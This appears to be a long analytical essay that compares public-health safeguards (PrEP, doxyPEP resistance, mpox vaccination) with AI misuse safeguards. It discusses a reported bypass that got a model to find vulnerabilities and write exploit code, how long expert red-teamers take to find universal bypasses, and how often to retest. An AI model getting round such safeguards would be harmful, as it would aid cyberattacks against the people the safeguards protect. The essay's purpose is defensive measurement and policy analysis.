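Suppose, with invented figures, that a restricted model would face 10 malicious attempts a year and a public one 10,000. The public model's safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to keep harm at the restricted model's level. A provider could also compare the new model with its previous public one. If the number of attempts stays the same but each success does five times as much harm, the new safeguards have to stop 80% of the attempts that would previously have succeeded.

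A provider might reasonably accept some additional harm in return for the benefits of a release, especially if attackers could get similar help elsewhere. But outsiders cannot weigh Fable 5's harms against its benefits without knowing how often people try to misuse it and how often they succeed.

Providers can also loosen safeguards after a release. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to interrupt fewer harmless requests over time, as it did with its biology update in August. Each change may be sensible by itself, but a provider that compares each version only with the one before may not notice a gradual loss of protection. It should also compare each version's miss rate with the one it relied on when it decided to release the model.

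Robert Trager and co-authors used formal models of competing AI developers to study the trade-off between safety and performance. In these models, progress in safety research can reduce the total risk, but it can also encourage developers to pursue so much extra performance that the total risk rises. For example, a developer that halves the risk from a given level of capability, then adds enough capability to triple the risk, ends up with 1.5 times the original risk.

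The models show that this outcome is possible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. Researchers would need to know what several companies would have released without their safeguards, and companies rarely publish that. They could record it by noting, before each release, which safeguards the decision depends on and what they would do if those safeguards turned out to be weaker.

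### Targets that rely on other people's safeguards

A hospital that neglects its repairs because AI providers have safeguards would resemble the Australian men who used condoms less often without taking PrEP themselves. Suppose safeguards stop 80% of attacks on the half of AI models that have them, and attackers do not switch models. The break-even factor is again 1.67. If successful attacks rise in proportion to the number of unrepaired flaws, a hospital that goes from 30 unrepaired flaws to 50 loses the whole benefit of the safeguards. If attackers do switch to unprotected models, a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

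No published study appears to have measured whether targets behave this way. News of a more capable model could instead frighten them into making repairs sooner. Projects that help defenders, such as Glasswing, could also encourage better security, much as PrEP programmes in Kenya may have encouraged condom use.

Researchers could compare how quickly organisations repair serious flaws before and after a provider announces new safeguards. The result would be hard to interpret if the provider announced a more capable model on the same day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It could help to survey security staff about whether they had postponed work because they expected AI companies to block attacks.

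### Why the idea fits misusers badly

A classifier protects the hospital that someone plans to attack. The attacker wasn't holding back for fear that the cyberattack would harm him, so the classifier gives him no reason to feel safer. If he makes more attempts after a provider adds one, it is probably because more of them fail.

Treating this as risk compensation would suggest the wrong remedy. A PrEP user may use condoms more often if a doctor reminds him that the tablets do not prevent gonorrhoea, but reminding an attacker that a classifier is imperfect would only encourage him to keep trying.

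The attacker may still be cautious about getting caught. If he believes that a provider now relies on its classifiers and no longer watches accounts closely, he may take more chances. A provider that improves its classifiers therefore has a reason to keep monitoring accounts just as carefully, even if successful attempts appear to fall.

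## Tracking how bacteria and attackers adapt

A safeguard can become less effective even when nobody takes more risks, because the bacteria or attackers it is meant to stop can adapt. For example, DoxyPEP, a dose of the antibiotic doxycycline taken after sex, still prevents most syphilis and chlamydia, but in Southern California its protection against gonorrhoea disappeared within about a year.

### Protection that ran out

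California recommended doxyPEP statewide in April 2023, after a trial in Seattle and San Francisco gave good results. Kaiser Permanente's *DoxyPEP protects against some STIs, but effectiveness against gonorrhea diminishes* (2026) describes how well it worked in ordinary use. Researchers examined the health records of 26,582 men who have sex with men and transgender women, all of whom had HIV or were taking PrEP and had taken at least one STI test between January 2023 and June 2025. The researchers estimated how much doxyPEP reduced each infection in the 90 days after a patient filled a prescription. CIDRAP News' *Study shows doxyPEP's diminished effectiveness against gonorrhea* gives their results and those of the earlier trial.

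| Infection | Reduction in the trial | Reduction in Southern California, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia | 88% | 66.5% |
| Syphilis | 87% | 60.7% |
| Gonorrhoea | 55% | −1.8% |

The figure of −1.8% doesn't show how doxyPEP's effectiveness against gonorrhoea changed over time. It fell from 42.3% in the first four months of 2023 to −15% by the end of the study. People may ask for doxyPEP when they are already taking more risks, which would make it look less effective than it is, so a negative figure probably doesn't mean that doxycycline makes gonorrhoea more likely.

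An average across the three infections would have hidden the loss of protection against gonorrhoea, because the average reduction was still about 42%. That protection had gone by about the spring of 2024, but the study did not appear until May 2026. In June 2024, the CDC advised clinicians nationwide to discuss doxyPEP with high-risk patients. This was good advice because doxyPEP still worked against syphilis and chlamydia, but a Los Angeles doctor who quoted the trial's 55% reduction in gonorrhoea would have been giving patients an outdated figure.

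### How resistance spreads

Doxycycline stops a bacterium from growing by attaching to the parts that make its proteins. Some gonorrhoea bacteria carry tetM, a gene for a protein that dislodges the drug. These bacteria existed long before doxyPEP, which gives them an advantage over those without the gene.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people have gonorrhoea and 100 of them have a resistant strain. Without doxyPEP, each case infects one other person, so the number of cases of each strain stays the same. Now suppose doxyPEP prevents 40% of infections with the ordinary strain and none with the resistant one. The next round of infections consists of 540 ordinary cases and 100 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 10% to about 16%. The share rises because the drug reduces the number of ordinary cases, even though no bacterium has changed.

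If s is the share of ordinary infections that the drug prevents, the ratio of resistant to ordinary cases grows by the same factor in every round:

ratio after n rounds = starting ratio × (1 / (1 − s))^n

| Rounds of infection | Resistant share if the drug prevents 10% of ordinary infections | Resistant share if it prevents 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 59% |
| 10 | 24% | 95% |
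| 20 | 48% | Over 99% |

The 10% column is closer to a population in which few people take doxyPEP. Resistance rises slowly there at first, so a programme can look stable for some time before protection falls. The formula leaves out any disadvantage resistance brings to the bacteria, such as slower growth, which would delay the rise. It also leaves out other uses of doxycycline, which would speed it up.

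Those other uses matter when judging how much resistance doxyPEP has caused. The share of American gonorrhoea samples with tetM rose from under 10% in 2020 to 30% in the first quarter of 2024, partly before any official recommendation. At a Seattle clinic, the share with tetracycline-resistance genes (doxycycline is a tetracycline) rose from 27% in 2017 to 70% by mid-2024. Paul Adamson, an infectious disease doctor in Los Angeles, told CIDRAP News that his patients were asking about doxyPEP before the trial results came out. He also pointed out that doctors now prescribe doxycycline more often to treat chlamydia.

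The Californian researchers found that tetM spread much faster soon after the state recommended doxyPEP, even though uptake was modest. They do not claim to have proved that doxyPEP caused this rise in resistance. They also found that doxyPEP gave some protection when 20% to 30% of local samples had tetM, but none once about half did.

That loss is larger than the measured rise in resistance would explain. If doxyPEP reduced all gonorrhoea by 42% when a quarter of the bacteria were resistant, it must have been preventing about 56% of infections with non-resistant bacteria. With half of the bacteria resistant, it should still have prevented about 28% of all cases. Resistance may have been more common among doxyPEP users and their partners than in the clinic samples, since selection for resistance is strongest where people take the drug. The users may also have been taking more risks by then.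 In either case, a planner who had estimated doxyPEP's remaining benefit from the average level of resistance would have been too optimistic.

Doxycycline still protects against syphilis and chlamydia because resistance to it has not become established in either. That protection may not last, since syphilis has already become widely resistant to another antibiotic, azithromycin.

### Fewer cases of syphilis, but not of gonorrhoea

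Results for whole populations show the same split. aidsmap's *DoxyPEP linked to reduction in syphilis and chlamydia among gay men* (2026) reports on 78,560 gay and bisexual men who had STI tests at 29 Australian clinics. Researchers projected the trend from before October 2023, when Australian clinicians published their first prescribing recommendations, and compared it with diagnoses over the next two years. Syphilis diagnoses were 55% lower than projected and chlamydia diagnoses were 36% lower. Gonorrhoea diagnoses were 11% higher, but this could be due to chance.

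About 15% of men in a 2024 Australian survey had used doxyPEP in the past year. If these men were otherwise typical and doxyPEP prevented 87% of their syphilis cases, total cases would fall by only 13%. The larger fall could have come from herd protection, or from use by the men most likely to catch and pass on syphilis. The projection could also have exaggerated the fall, because it assumed that the earlier trend would have continued for two more years.

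The Seattle area had 2,921 syphilis cases in just over two years of doxyPEP, about half the 5,952 that researchers expected from earlier trends, according to aidsmap's *DoxyPEP halves overall syphilis cases, with possible indirect benefits for women*. Cases fell by 53% among men and 47% among women, although doctors rarely prescribe doxyPEP to women. The fall among women may reflect herd protection, but its size could also mean that something else was reducing syphilis at the same time. DoxyPEP may also hide some cases, because a dose that fails to clear the infection can suppress early symptoms and delay a positive test. Nobody yet knows how often this happens.

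### Why condoms and the HPV vaccine have held up better

The HPV vaccine could in theory have the same problem as doxyPEP. It covers only certain types of the virus, so other types might take their place, a process called type replacement. Similarly, after children began to receive vaccines against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, strains the vaccines didn't cover became more common.

So far, surveys of HPV have found no clear and consistent sign that other types are replacing those the vaccines target, although some have found small increases in individual types. The Swedish studies are reassuring because they counted disease regardless of which type caused it, and still found much less cervical cancer among girls vaccinated early and fewer high-grade lesions among unvaccinated women once coverage was high. That would be surprising if other dangerous types had largely taken over.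 A slow replacement could still take decades to show up as cancer.

HPV types probably benefit less from each other's removal than strains of gonorrhoea do. One person can carry several HPV types at once, so removing one does not necessarily help another. The virus also changes slowly because it relies on the host cell's accurate machinery to copy its DNA.

Condoms give bacteria and viruses even less to adapt to. Latex blocks a resistant gonorrhoea bacterium as well as an ordinary one, and a bacterium cannot get through it by acquiring a gene such as tetM. If condoms prevent 40% of infections with each strain, 900 ordinary cases and 100 resistant ones fall to 540 and 60, and the resistant share stays at 10%. Condoms may, however, favour infections that spread between areas of uncovered skin, such as herpes, over those that spread through fluids.

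A safety classifier is more like doxycycline than like a condom, because it stops some versions of a harmful request and misses others. Attackers keep using the versions that get through. In June 2026, one report of such a bypass led to the withdrawal of two leading AI models.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for trusted organisations. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

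The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that it required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to the models. The letter cited a power to control new technologies essential to national security, and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the government's worry about foreign intelligence services has some basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. For years the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

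The government has said little publicly about its reasons. In June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor an explanation, and that some people suspected it of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. But David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration hoped Anthropic "remediates the safety issue" so that Fable could return to general release, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). His statement supports Anthropic's account that the bypass prompted the order, but it does not explain how dangerous officials thought the bypass was.

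Anthropic argues that it was not very dangerous. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that the company tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so an attacker did not need Fable 5 to get those outputs.

This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked, and it comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. Officials also had less information on 12 June than Anthropic had after more than two weeks of joint review. Even so, if Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension prevented little misuse of the kind Amazon reported, and it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find flaws.

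On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that on 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms.

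A temporary block on cybersecurity questions might have contained the problem and would have left most other uses running. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a similar block on almost all biology questions. But the order applied to the models themselves, so blocking cybersecurity questions would not have satisfied it.

This was difficult partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same work. A scale would help most if developers and officials agreed in advance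 which scores justify a new classifier and which a suspension.

### How long testers need to find a bypass

Anthropic described the Amazon technique as narrow. A universal bypass, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, is more serious. The UK's AI Security Institute employs experts to look for universal bypasses, and the time they take to find one is among the few repeated measurements of how well AI safeguards resist attack.

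In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts got past the biology safeguards of one in 10 minutes using a technique that was already public. The other took them over 7 hours and required a new technique. In 2026 the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder, it took about six hours to develop a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal bypasses for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours.

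| System | Kind of misuse | Time to find a universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| First of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The table does not show that progress stopped after 2025. The institute has usually found biological safeguards harder to bypass than others, so six hours on a cyber safeguard may be an improvement. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also gave the testers the exact rules, the reasoning of the system that checks answers, and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Real attackers would not have this information and would probably need longer. The testers also gain experience from one model to the next, so safeguards could be improving even if the time needed to bypass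 them stays the same.

But the institute has found a universal bypass in every system covered by its 2025 report, and a safeguard that withstands a day of expert work will not hold indefinitely. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. It attributes the differences in difficulty mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

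OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5.6 shows how a good result can mislead. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips to search automatically for universal bypasses. Its best attack initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The institute still found other universal bypasses. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expects to find more like them.

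The next model did better on at least one measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes Astra as significantly harder to bypass than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI reports elsewhere that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber bypass tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures measure refusals by the models themselves, which are one layer of the system, and can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to bypass the safeguards.

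### Blind selection and deliberate search

Gonorrhoea bacteria adapt to doxycycline through natural selection. Some happen to carry the resistance gene tetM, and their descendants become more common over months or years as the drug removes the others. An attacker can adapt deliberately, by reading a refusal, guessing what triggered it and changing his approach within a minute. He can also use software that tries thousands of variations and keeps those that work, which resembles natural selection but takes hours. He can then share a successful technique with people who could not have found it themselves.

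Defenders of AI systems can also move much faster than doctors. Nobody can update the doxycycline tablets already in people's homes to work against bacteria that carry tetM. The US regulator approved two new gonorrhoea drugs in late 2025, but new antibiotics usually take many years to develop. Anthropic trained and released a new classifier within three weeks, and it protected against the reported technique wherever Fable 5 was available. This advantage does not extend to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

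Attackers are harder to track than bacteria because they can keep their methods secret. A laboratory can find the resistance gene tetM in any sample that contains it, but an attacker who has a private bypass can use it sparingly and tell nobody. Anthropic has tried to learn of more bypasses by inviting outside researchers to submit them and setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The reports will still come mostly from people who want the company to fix the problem.

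Repeated fixes could also make the system steadily less useful, even if each one works, if every new bypass leads to a classifier that blocks a few more harmless requests. Providers therefore need to narrow their classifiers later, then check that the old bypasses have not started working again.

### What to monitor and how often to retest

A provider can estimate how often to look for new bypasses from how quickly they appear and how quickly it can fix them:

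share of time exposed = (time to notice + time to fix) / (time until the next bypass + time to notice + time to fix)

In an invented example, attackers find a new bypass an average of 60 days after each fix, the provider takes five days to fix it, and only scheduled tests reveal it. With a test every 90 days, a bypass goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average, and the system is exposed 45% of the time. Weekly tests cut this to 12%. Daily tests cut it only to about 8%, because most of the remaining exposure comes from the five-day fix, so the provider would then gain more from faster fixes than from more frequent tests. The calculation assumes that every test finds the bypass, so real exposure would be higher.

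Experts have found universal bypasses within hours, so a leading model needs testing far more often than once a year. The schedule below is a reasonable starting point, and a provider could shorten the intervals if new bypasses appear often.

| What to measure | Closest STI equivalent | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether known bypasses still fail | Checking samples for tetM | After every change to the model or its safeguards, and weekly |
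| How long experts need to find a new bypass | Looking for new kinds of resistance | Before each release and every month or two afterwards |
| The miss rate for each kind of misuse | Effectiveness against each infection | At every expert test |
| What models without safeguards can do | None | When a more capable open-weight model appears |
| How often honest users face interruptions | Side effects | Continuously |

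Retesting known bypasses takes little work because software can do most of it. OpenAI did this for Astra, using techniques that testers had found in earlier rounds. Retesting is necessary even if attackers learn nothing new, because a new model can be easier to misuse than the last. On OpenAI's tests of refusals in biology, the safety score for the most severe requests fell from 0.958 for GPT-5.5 to 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 0.998 for Astra. A provider that reused GPT-5.5's score for the next model would have missed this small drop.

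Searching for new bypasses takes skilled people, preferably including some from outside the company. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute tests systems before and after release and passes its findings to the developers. The people who find a bypass should also test the repair. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

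Each published miss rate should include the test date, the model version and the kinds of attack that testers tried. The trial's figure of 55% for doxyPEP and gonorrhoea was a fair measurement at the time. Patients in Southern California needed to know that it no longer applied to them, and the clinics' samples already contained most of the evidence for that.

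## Working out whether vaccination or behaviour caused a decline

When harm falls soon after several measures begin, any of them can look like the cause. The 2022 mpox outbreak gives the most direct comparison of vaccination with behaviour change. Men at risk reduced their number of partners, health services vaccinated them, and many of those with the most partners became immune through infection. Cases fell sharply within months, but researchers still disagree about how much each of these three factors contributed.

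Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus and spreads through close contact, including sex. *Public Health Impact of the MVA-BN Vaccine During the 2022 Mpox Outbreak* (Katsandres, Scheele and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 outbreak as the first in which mpox kept spreading between people outside Africa. The outbreak reached more than 100 countries and mostly affected men who have sex with men. The United States had about 32,000 cases and 60 deaths.

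MVA-BN, an existing smallpox vaccine, also protects against mpox. People receive two doses about four weeks apart, and protection takes around two weeks to develop after the first. Haverkate, Willemstein and colleagues (2024), in *Factors potentially contributing to the decline of the mpox outbreak*, estimated that full vaccination was 68% effective in the Netherlands. Their confidence interval runs from 4% to 90%, but larger studies elsewhere found two doses to be 66% to 89% effective. The vaccine clearly worked, but many men received it late.

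### What dates and surveys can settle

| Place | When cases peaked in 2022 | When preventive vaccination began |
|---|---|---|
| Paris region | Week of 27 June | 11 July |
| Netherlands | Early July | 25 July |
| United Kingdom | Week of 11 July | 16–17 July |
| United States | August | 26 June |

Cases in the three European outbreaks peaked before preventive vaccination began, so it cannot have started the decline. The Netherlands was down to about five cases a day by the time vaccination could have had much effect there. A few contacts of known cases had received the vaccine earlier, but often too late to help. In the Paris region, contacts received only 468 doses before 11 July.

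Behaviour change and immunity from infection were both increasing in June, so the dates do not show which of them made the European outbreaks decline. In the United States, vaccination began weeks before the peak, so the dates do not rule out vaccination, behaviour change or immunity from infection as the cause.

Surveys can show whether people changed their behaviour. *Temporary adaptations to sexual behaviour during the mpox outbreak in 23 countries* (Prochazka, Vinti and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 16,875 dating-app users in May 2023. About half (50.9%) said they had changed their sexual behaviour because of mpox, and 93% of those had reduced their number of partners. Respondents were recalling events from up to a year earlier, and people worried about mpox may have been more likely to answer.

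Dutch evidence conflicts on whether men changed their behaviour. Half of the men in an August 2022 survey said they had cut their number of partners. But Haverkate and colleagues found no clear fall in partners, sex without condoms or other STIs in the records of PrEP users at sexual health clinics. The clinics had asked about the previous six months, which could hide a short change. A man who usually has two partners a month and halves that for two months would report 10 partners instead of 12.

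### What the models found

To estimate how many cases each measure prevented, researchers build a computer model of the outbreak. They adjust its unknown values until the simulated cases resemble the recorded ones, then run it again with either vaccination or behaviour change removed. The extra cases in the second run are the estimate of how many that measure prevented. The second run can't be checked against recorded cases, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

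| Place | Main result | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Washington DC | Vaccination alone prevented 79% of cases, behaviour change alone 25%, and both together 84% | One year |
| Paris region | Behaviour change prevented 68% of cases | To the end of August 2022 |
| Italy | The reproduction number fell from 1.97 to 0.87, mainly through behaviour change | To February 2023 |
| Berlin | Behaviour change and immunity from infection ended the wave, with little help from vaccination | To the end of October 2022 |
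| United Kingdom | Behaviour change and immunity from infection turned the wave, and vaccination prevented a second one | To March 2023 |
| Los Angeles County | Cases would have been 28% higher without vaccination, and 95% higher if behaviour had changed three weeks later | 40 weeks from July 2022 |

The Washington figures come from *Modelling the impact of vaccination and sexual behaviour adaptations on mpox cases* (Clay, Asher and colleagues, 2024), which found that behaviour change probably caused the first fall in cases, although vaccination prevented more cases over the year. Behaviour change alone would have reduced the total number of cases but made the outbreak last longer, because people who avoid infection for a few months can still catch the virus later.

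*The decline of the 2022 Italian mpox epidemic* (Guzzetta, Marziano and colleagues, 2024) estimated that sexual transmission fell by 61% in the general network of partners and by 87% in clubs. The average number of people each case infected fell below 1 around the time vaccination began on 8 August. Behaviour change was not entirely responsible for this, because health workers were also tracing and testing the contacts of known cases. According to the model, infections could have doubled without this work.

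*Role of behaviour change in controlling the 2022 Paris mpox outbreak* (Maniscalco, Robineau and colleagues, 2026) compared several explanations for the decline. Immunity from infection alone could explain it only if doctors had detected 4% of cases and about half of the men at risk had caught mpox, but studies in similar countries suggest that doctors detected 60% to 80% of cases. The model fitted best when 49% of men reduced their sexual contacts by 93%. In a separate survey, 46% of men in the region said they had reduced their number of partners. This supports the model's estimate of how many men changed their behaviour, but not its estimate of how much. The estimate that 68% of cases were prevented is also very uncertain, ranging from 15% to 99%.

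*Behavior change and infection induced immunity led to the decline* (Gubela, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives immunity a larger role in Berlin's decline. In its model, contacts fell to about half their usual level in June, and by the end of the outbreak 58% of men with at least two partners in three weeks had caught mpox, compared with 8% of other men. Without behaviour change, the model still produced a decline, but 20% of gay men were infected instead of 12%, and the results fitted the recorded cases less well.

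### Why the models disagree

The studies disagree partly because the places themselves differed. Vaccination had more time to work in the United States, where it began well before the peak. The studies also covered different periods. The Paris study ended seven weeks after preventive vaccination began, while the Washington study covered a full year. If Clay and colleagues had stopped counting in early autumn, they would probably have credited behaviour change with most of the benefit.

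The models also rest on different assumptions about undetected cases. Gubela and colleagues estimated that doctors diagnosed about 25% of infections, which agrees with a survey of antibodies in Berlin. Maniscalco and colleagues assumed 60% for Paris. The lower the share diagnosed, the more people had become immune through undetected infections, and the less behaviour change is needed to explain the decline. An assumption of 20% fitted the Paris data much worse, so the share diagnosed may really have differed between the two cities. But an antibody survey in Paris would have been stronger evidence than the model's fit.

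Models represent behaviour in different ways as well. Clay and colleagues had survey data on partners, but they also used the amount of discussion of mpox in LGBTQ+ communities on Reddit as a measure of concern. Nobody has shown that Reddit posts track how often people have sex. In the Italian model, the size of the behaviour change was whatever made the simulated cases match the real ones. That estimate could therefore include the effect of anything else that reduced transmission after early June, such as the end of Pride events.

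Liang, Suen and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *A Microsimulation Model of Mpox in Los Angeles County*, lowering the model's infection rate for August until its results matched the recorded cases. They assumed that people of the same age and ethnicity had the same rate of transmission. Such a model cannot account for a slowdown that occurs when the few men with the most partners become immune, so it probably overestimates the effect of behaviour change.

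The percentage of cases prevented also depends on how large the outbreak would have been without any measures. Katsandres and colleagues describe a model of England in which vaccination alone would have prevented 9.8% of infections, or 16,441, which implies about 168,000 infections without any measures. *The role of vaccination and public awareness in forecasts of Mpox incidence* (Brand, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2023) predicted 11,601 cases for the whole UK without vaccination or behaviour change. Undiagnosed infections explain only part of the difference. In the first model the measures prevented 98% of infections, while the second implies that they prevented about 63% of cases in largely the same outbreak.

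The review *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025* found 13 studies that used real data to evaluate measures against the 2022–23 outbreak. Despite the differences between models, most of these studies identified behaviour change as a key factor. In Europe, the dates alone rule out preventive vaccination as the cause of the first decline, but estimates of how much was due to behaviour change and how much to immunity from infection still depend on the models.

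### Ending a wave and preventing its return

A measure can prevent the next wave of infections even if it comes too late to end the current one. Brand and colleagues compared what would happen with and without vaccination as people returned to their usual behaviour.

| Time taken to return to usual behaviour | Cases by March 2023 with vaccination | Cases by March 2023 without vaccination |
|---|---|---|
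| 4 weeks | 4,114 | 8,523 |
| 12 weeks | 3,998 | 7,201 |

These are cases among men who have sex with men. Vaccination did not cause the summer decline, but it prevented about half of the cases that would otherwise have occurred by March. The estimates of cases without vaccination are very uncertain, and the lower end of each range is under 5,000. The UK had enough vaccine for only about 6.5% of sexually active men in this group. Offering it to them at random would have done almost no good, so the benefit came from giving it to the men with the most partners.

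In the Los Angeles model, the number of cases vaccination prevented depended greatly on how people behaved. With behaviour as it was, vaccination prevented 656 cases, or 22%. If behaviour had returned fully to normal in October, the same programme would have prevented 63,751 cases, or 83%. Each figure applies only to one pattern of behaviour, so neither is the true effect of the vaccine.

About two-thirds of the people who told Prochazka and colleagues that they had changed their behaviour had reversed the changes by May 2023. People with two vaccine doses were much less likely than unvaccinated people to be keeping the changes up. This was a sensible form of risk compensation, because the vaccine allowed people to resume their sex lives with less danger. It also makes the effects of vaccination and behaviour hard to separate. Without a vaccine, some people might have stayed cautious for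 longer, so a model that removes vaccination but leaves behaviour unchanged could overestimate how many more cases there would have been.

Immunity from infection also helped to prevent mpox from returning. Gubela and colleagues simulated new arrivals of the virus in Berlin after the first wave. With immunity from both infection and vaccination, 95% of simulations produced no cases beyond the people who brought the virus in, compared with 54% with immunity from infection alone and 3% with immunity from vaccination alone. Infection had mostly reached men with many partners, while vaccination was spread more evenly. A study that ignored past infections would therefore overestimate how much the vaccine contributed to the low case numbers in the following years.

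Later events can also test a model. Under the Los Angeles model, mpox would have disappeared from the county by March 2023, but small clusters continued through 2024. Paredes, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence*, compared the genes of viruses from Los Angeles with others from around the world. They estimated that new arrivals of the virus directly accounted for 20% to 30% of new cases. Each case in the county infected fewer than one other person on average, so local spread would have died out without repeated arrivals from elsewhere. The original model matched the 2022 outbreak well but left out these arrivals.

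### Dividing the credit

In Washington, vaccination alone prevented 79% of cases and behaviour change alone prevented 25%. These add up to 104%, which is impossible. The two overlap, because either measure could have prevented some of the same cases. Multiplying the shares that each measure fails to prevent, as for two independent barriers, gives a better answer:

1 − (0.21 × 0.75) = 84%

This matches the model's result for both measures together, but it doesn't show how much of the 84% is due to each, because that depends on which one comes first.

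| Order | Credit to vaccination | Credit to behaviour change |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination first | 79 points | 5 points |
| Behaviour change first | 59 points | 25 points |
| Average of the two | 69 points | 15 points |

Economists call the average the Shapley value and use it to divide the gains from cooperation. It is a fair convention, not a finding about the outbreak. A planner deciding whether to add vaccination to existing behaviour change needs the 59-point figure, and one deciding whether to add behaviour change to existing vaccination needs the 5-point figure.

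The product rule may not hold in an epidemic, because preventing one infection also prevents those that would have followed from it. If R0 is 2 and two measures each cut transmission by 30%, the simplest epidemic model predicts that about 80% of people catch the infection with neither measure and about 51% with one. Each measure alone prevents about 36% of infections, so the product rule predicts that both would prevent 59%. But together they reduce the reproduction number to 0.98, so a few early cases never grow into an epidemic and nearly all infections are prevented.

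In a model of the whole United States by Lin and colleagues, which Katsandres and colleagues describe, vaccination alone prevented 21.2% of cases and behaviour change alone prevented 15.4%. Together they prevented 64%, far more than the 33% the product rule would give. The match in Washington may therefore be a coincidence.

Katsandres and colleagues, one of whom works for the vaccine's manufacturer, converted these percentages into numbers of cases. They credit vaccination alone with preventing 8,096 American cases, behaviour change alone with 5,478, and both together with 53,499. These figures can't be compared directly, because they assume that without any measures there would have been about 38,000, 36,000 and 84,000 cases respectively. If the total is set at 84,000 for all three, vaccination alone would have prevented about 17,700 cases and behaviour change alone about 12,900. The two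 measures together still prevented more cases than the sum of their separate effects, but the difference is much smaller than in the published figures.

### What the same judgement would need for AI misuse

Suppose cyberattacks using AI fell by half next year. AI companies might credit their classifiers, hospitals their repairs and the police their arrests. To judge between these explanations, researchers would need four kinds of information.

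| Information | What mpox researchers had | What exists for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Surveys of how many partners people had | Each provider's records of its own users |
| Harms | Compulsory reports of diagnosed cases | Partial reports from companies, victims and government agencies |
| Dates and uptake | The number of vaccine doses given each week | Announcements of major changes, with few figures on repairs at targets |
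| A comparison group | None, so they used models | None so far, though a staggered introduction could create one |

We need to count attempts because harm can fall even when safeguards have not improved. If 1,000 attempts lead to 50 successful attacks one year and 500 lead to 25 the next, 5% of attempts succeed in both years. The safeguards may have contributed to the decline by discouraging people from trying, but other factors may also have reduced the number of attackers.

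Even the effects of well-publicised safeguards are hard to identify from dates, because many changes happen close together. Between April and August 2026, Anthropic gave defenders early access to a new model, released Fable 5, suspended it, brought it back with a new classifier and loosened its biology safeguards. If attacks had fallen that autumn, the timing could have fitted several explanations. The suspension was a better test, because nobody could use Fable 5 for almost three weeks. But detecting any dip would have required a daily count of attacks, and attackers could have used other models.

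Each existing source of data on AI misuse is incomplete. A company's threat reports can describe how its own users misused a model, but not what they did after switching to a rival or an open-weight model. National cyber agencies, such as the one that reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks in Britain, can examine attacks involving any model. But they depend on victims coming forward, and the traces of an attack may not show whether the attacker used AI. An apparent rise in AI-assisted attacks could be partly due to investigators looking harder for signs of AI, just as more testing can raise the number of recorded STIs.

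### What the new laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The law covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's files, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
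- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
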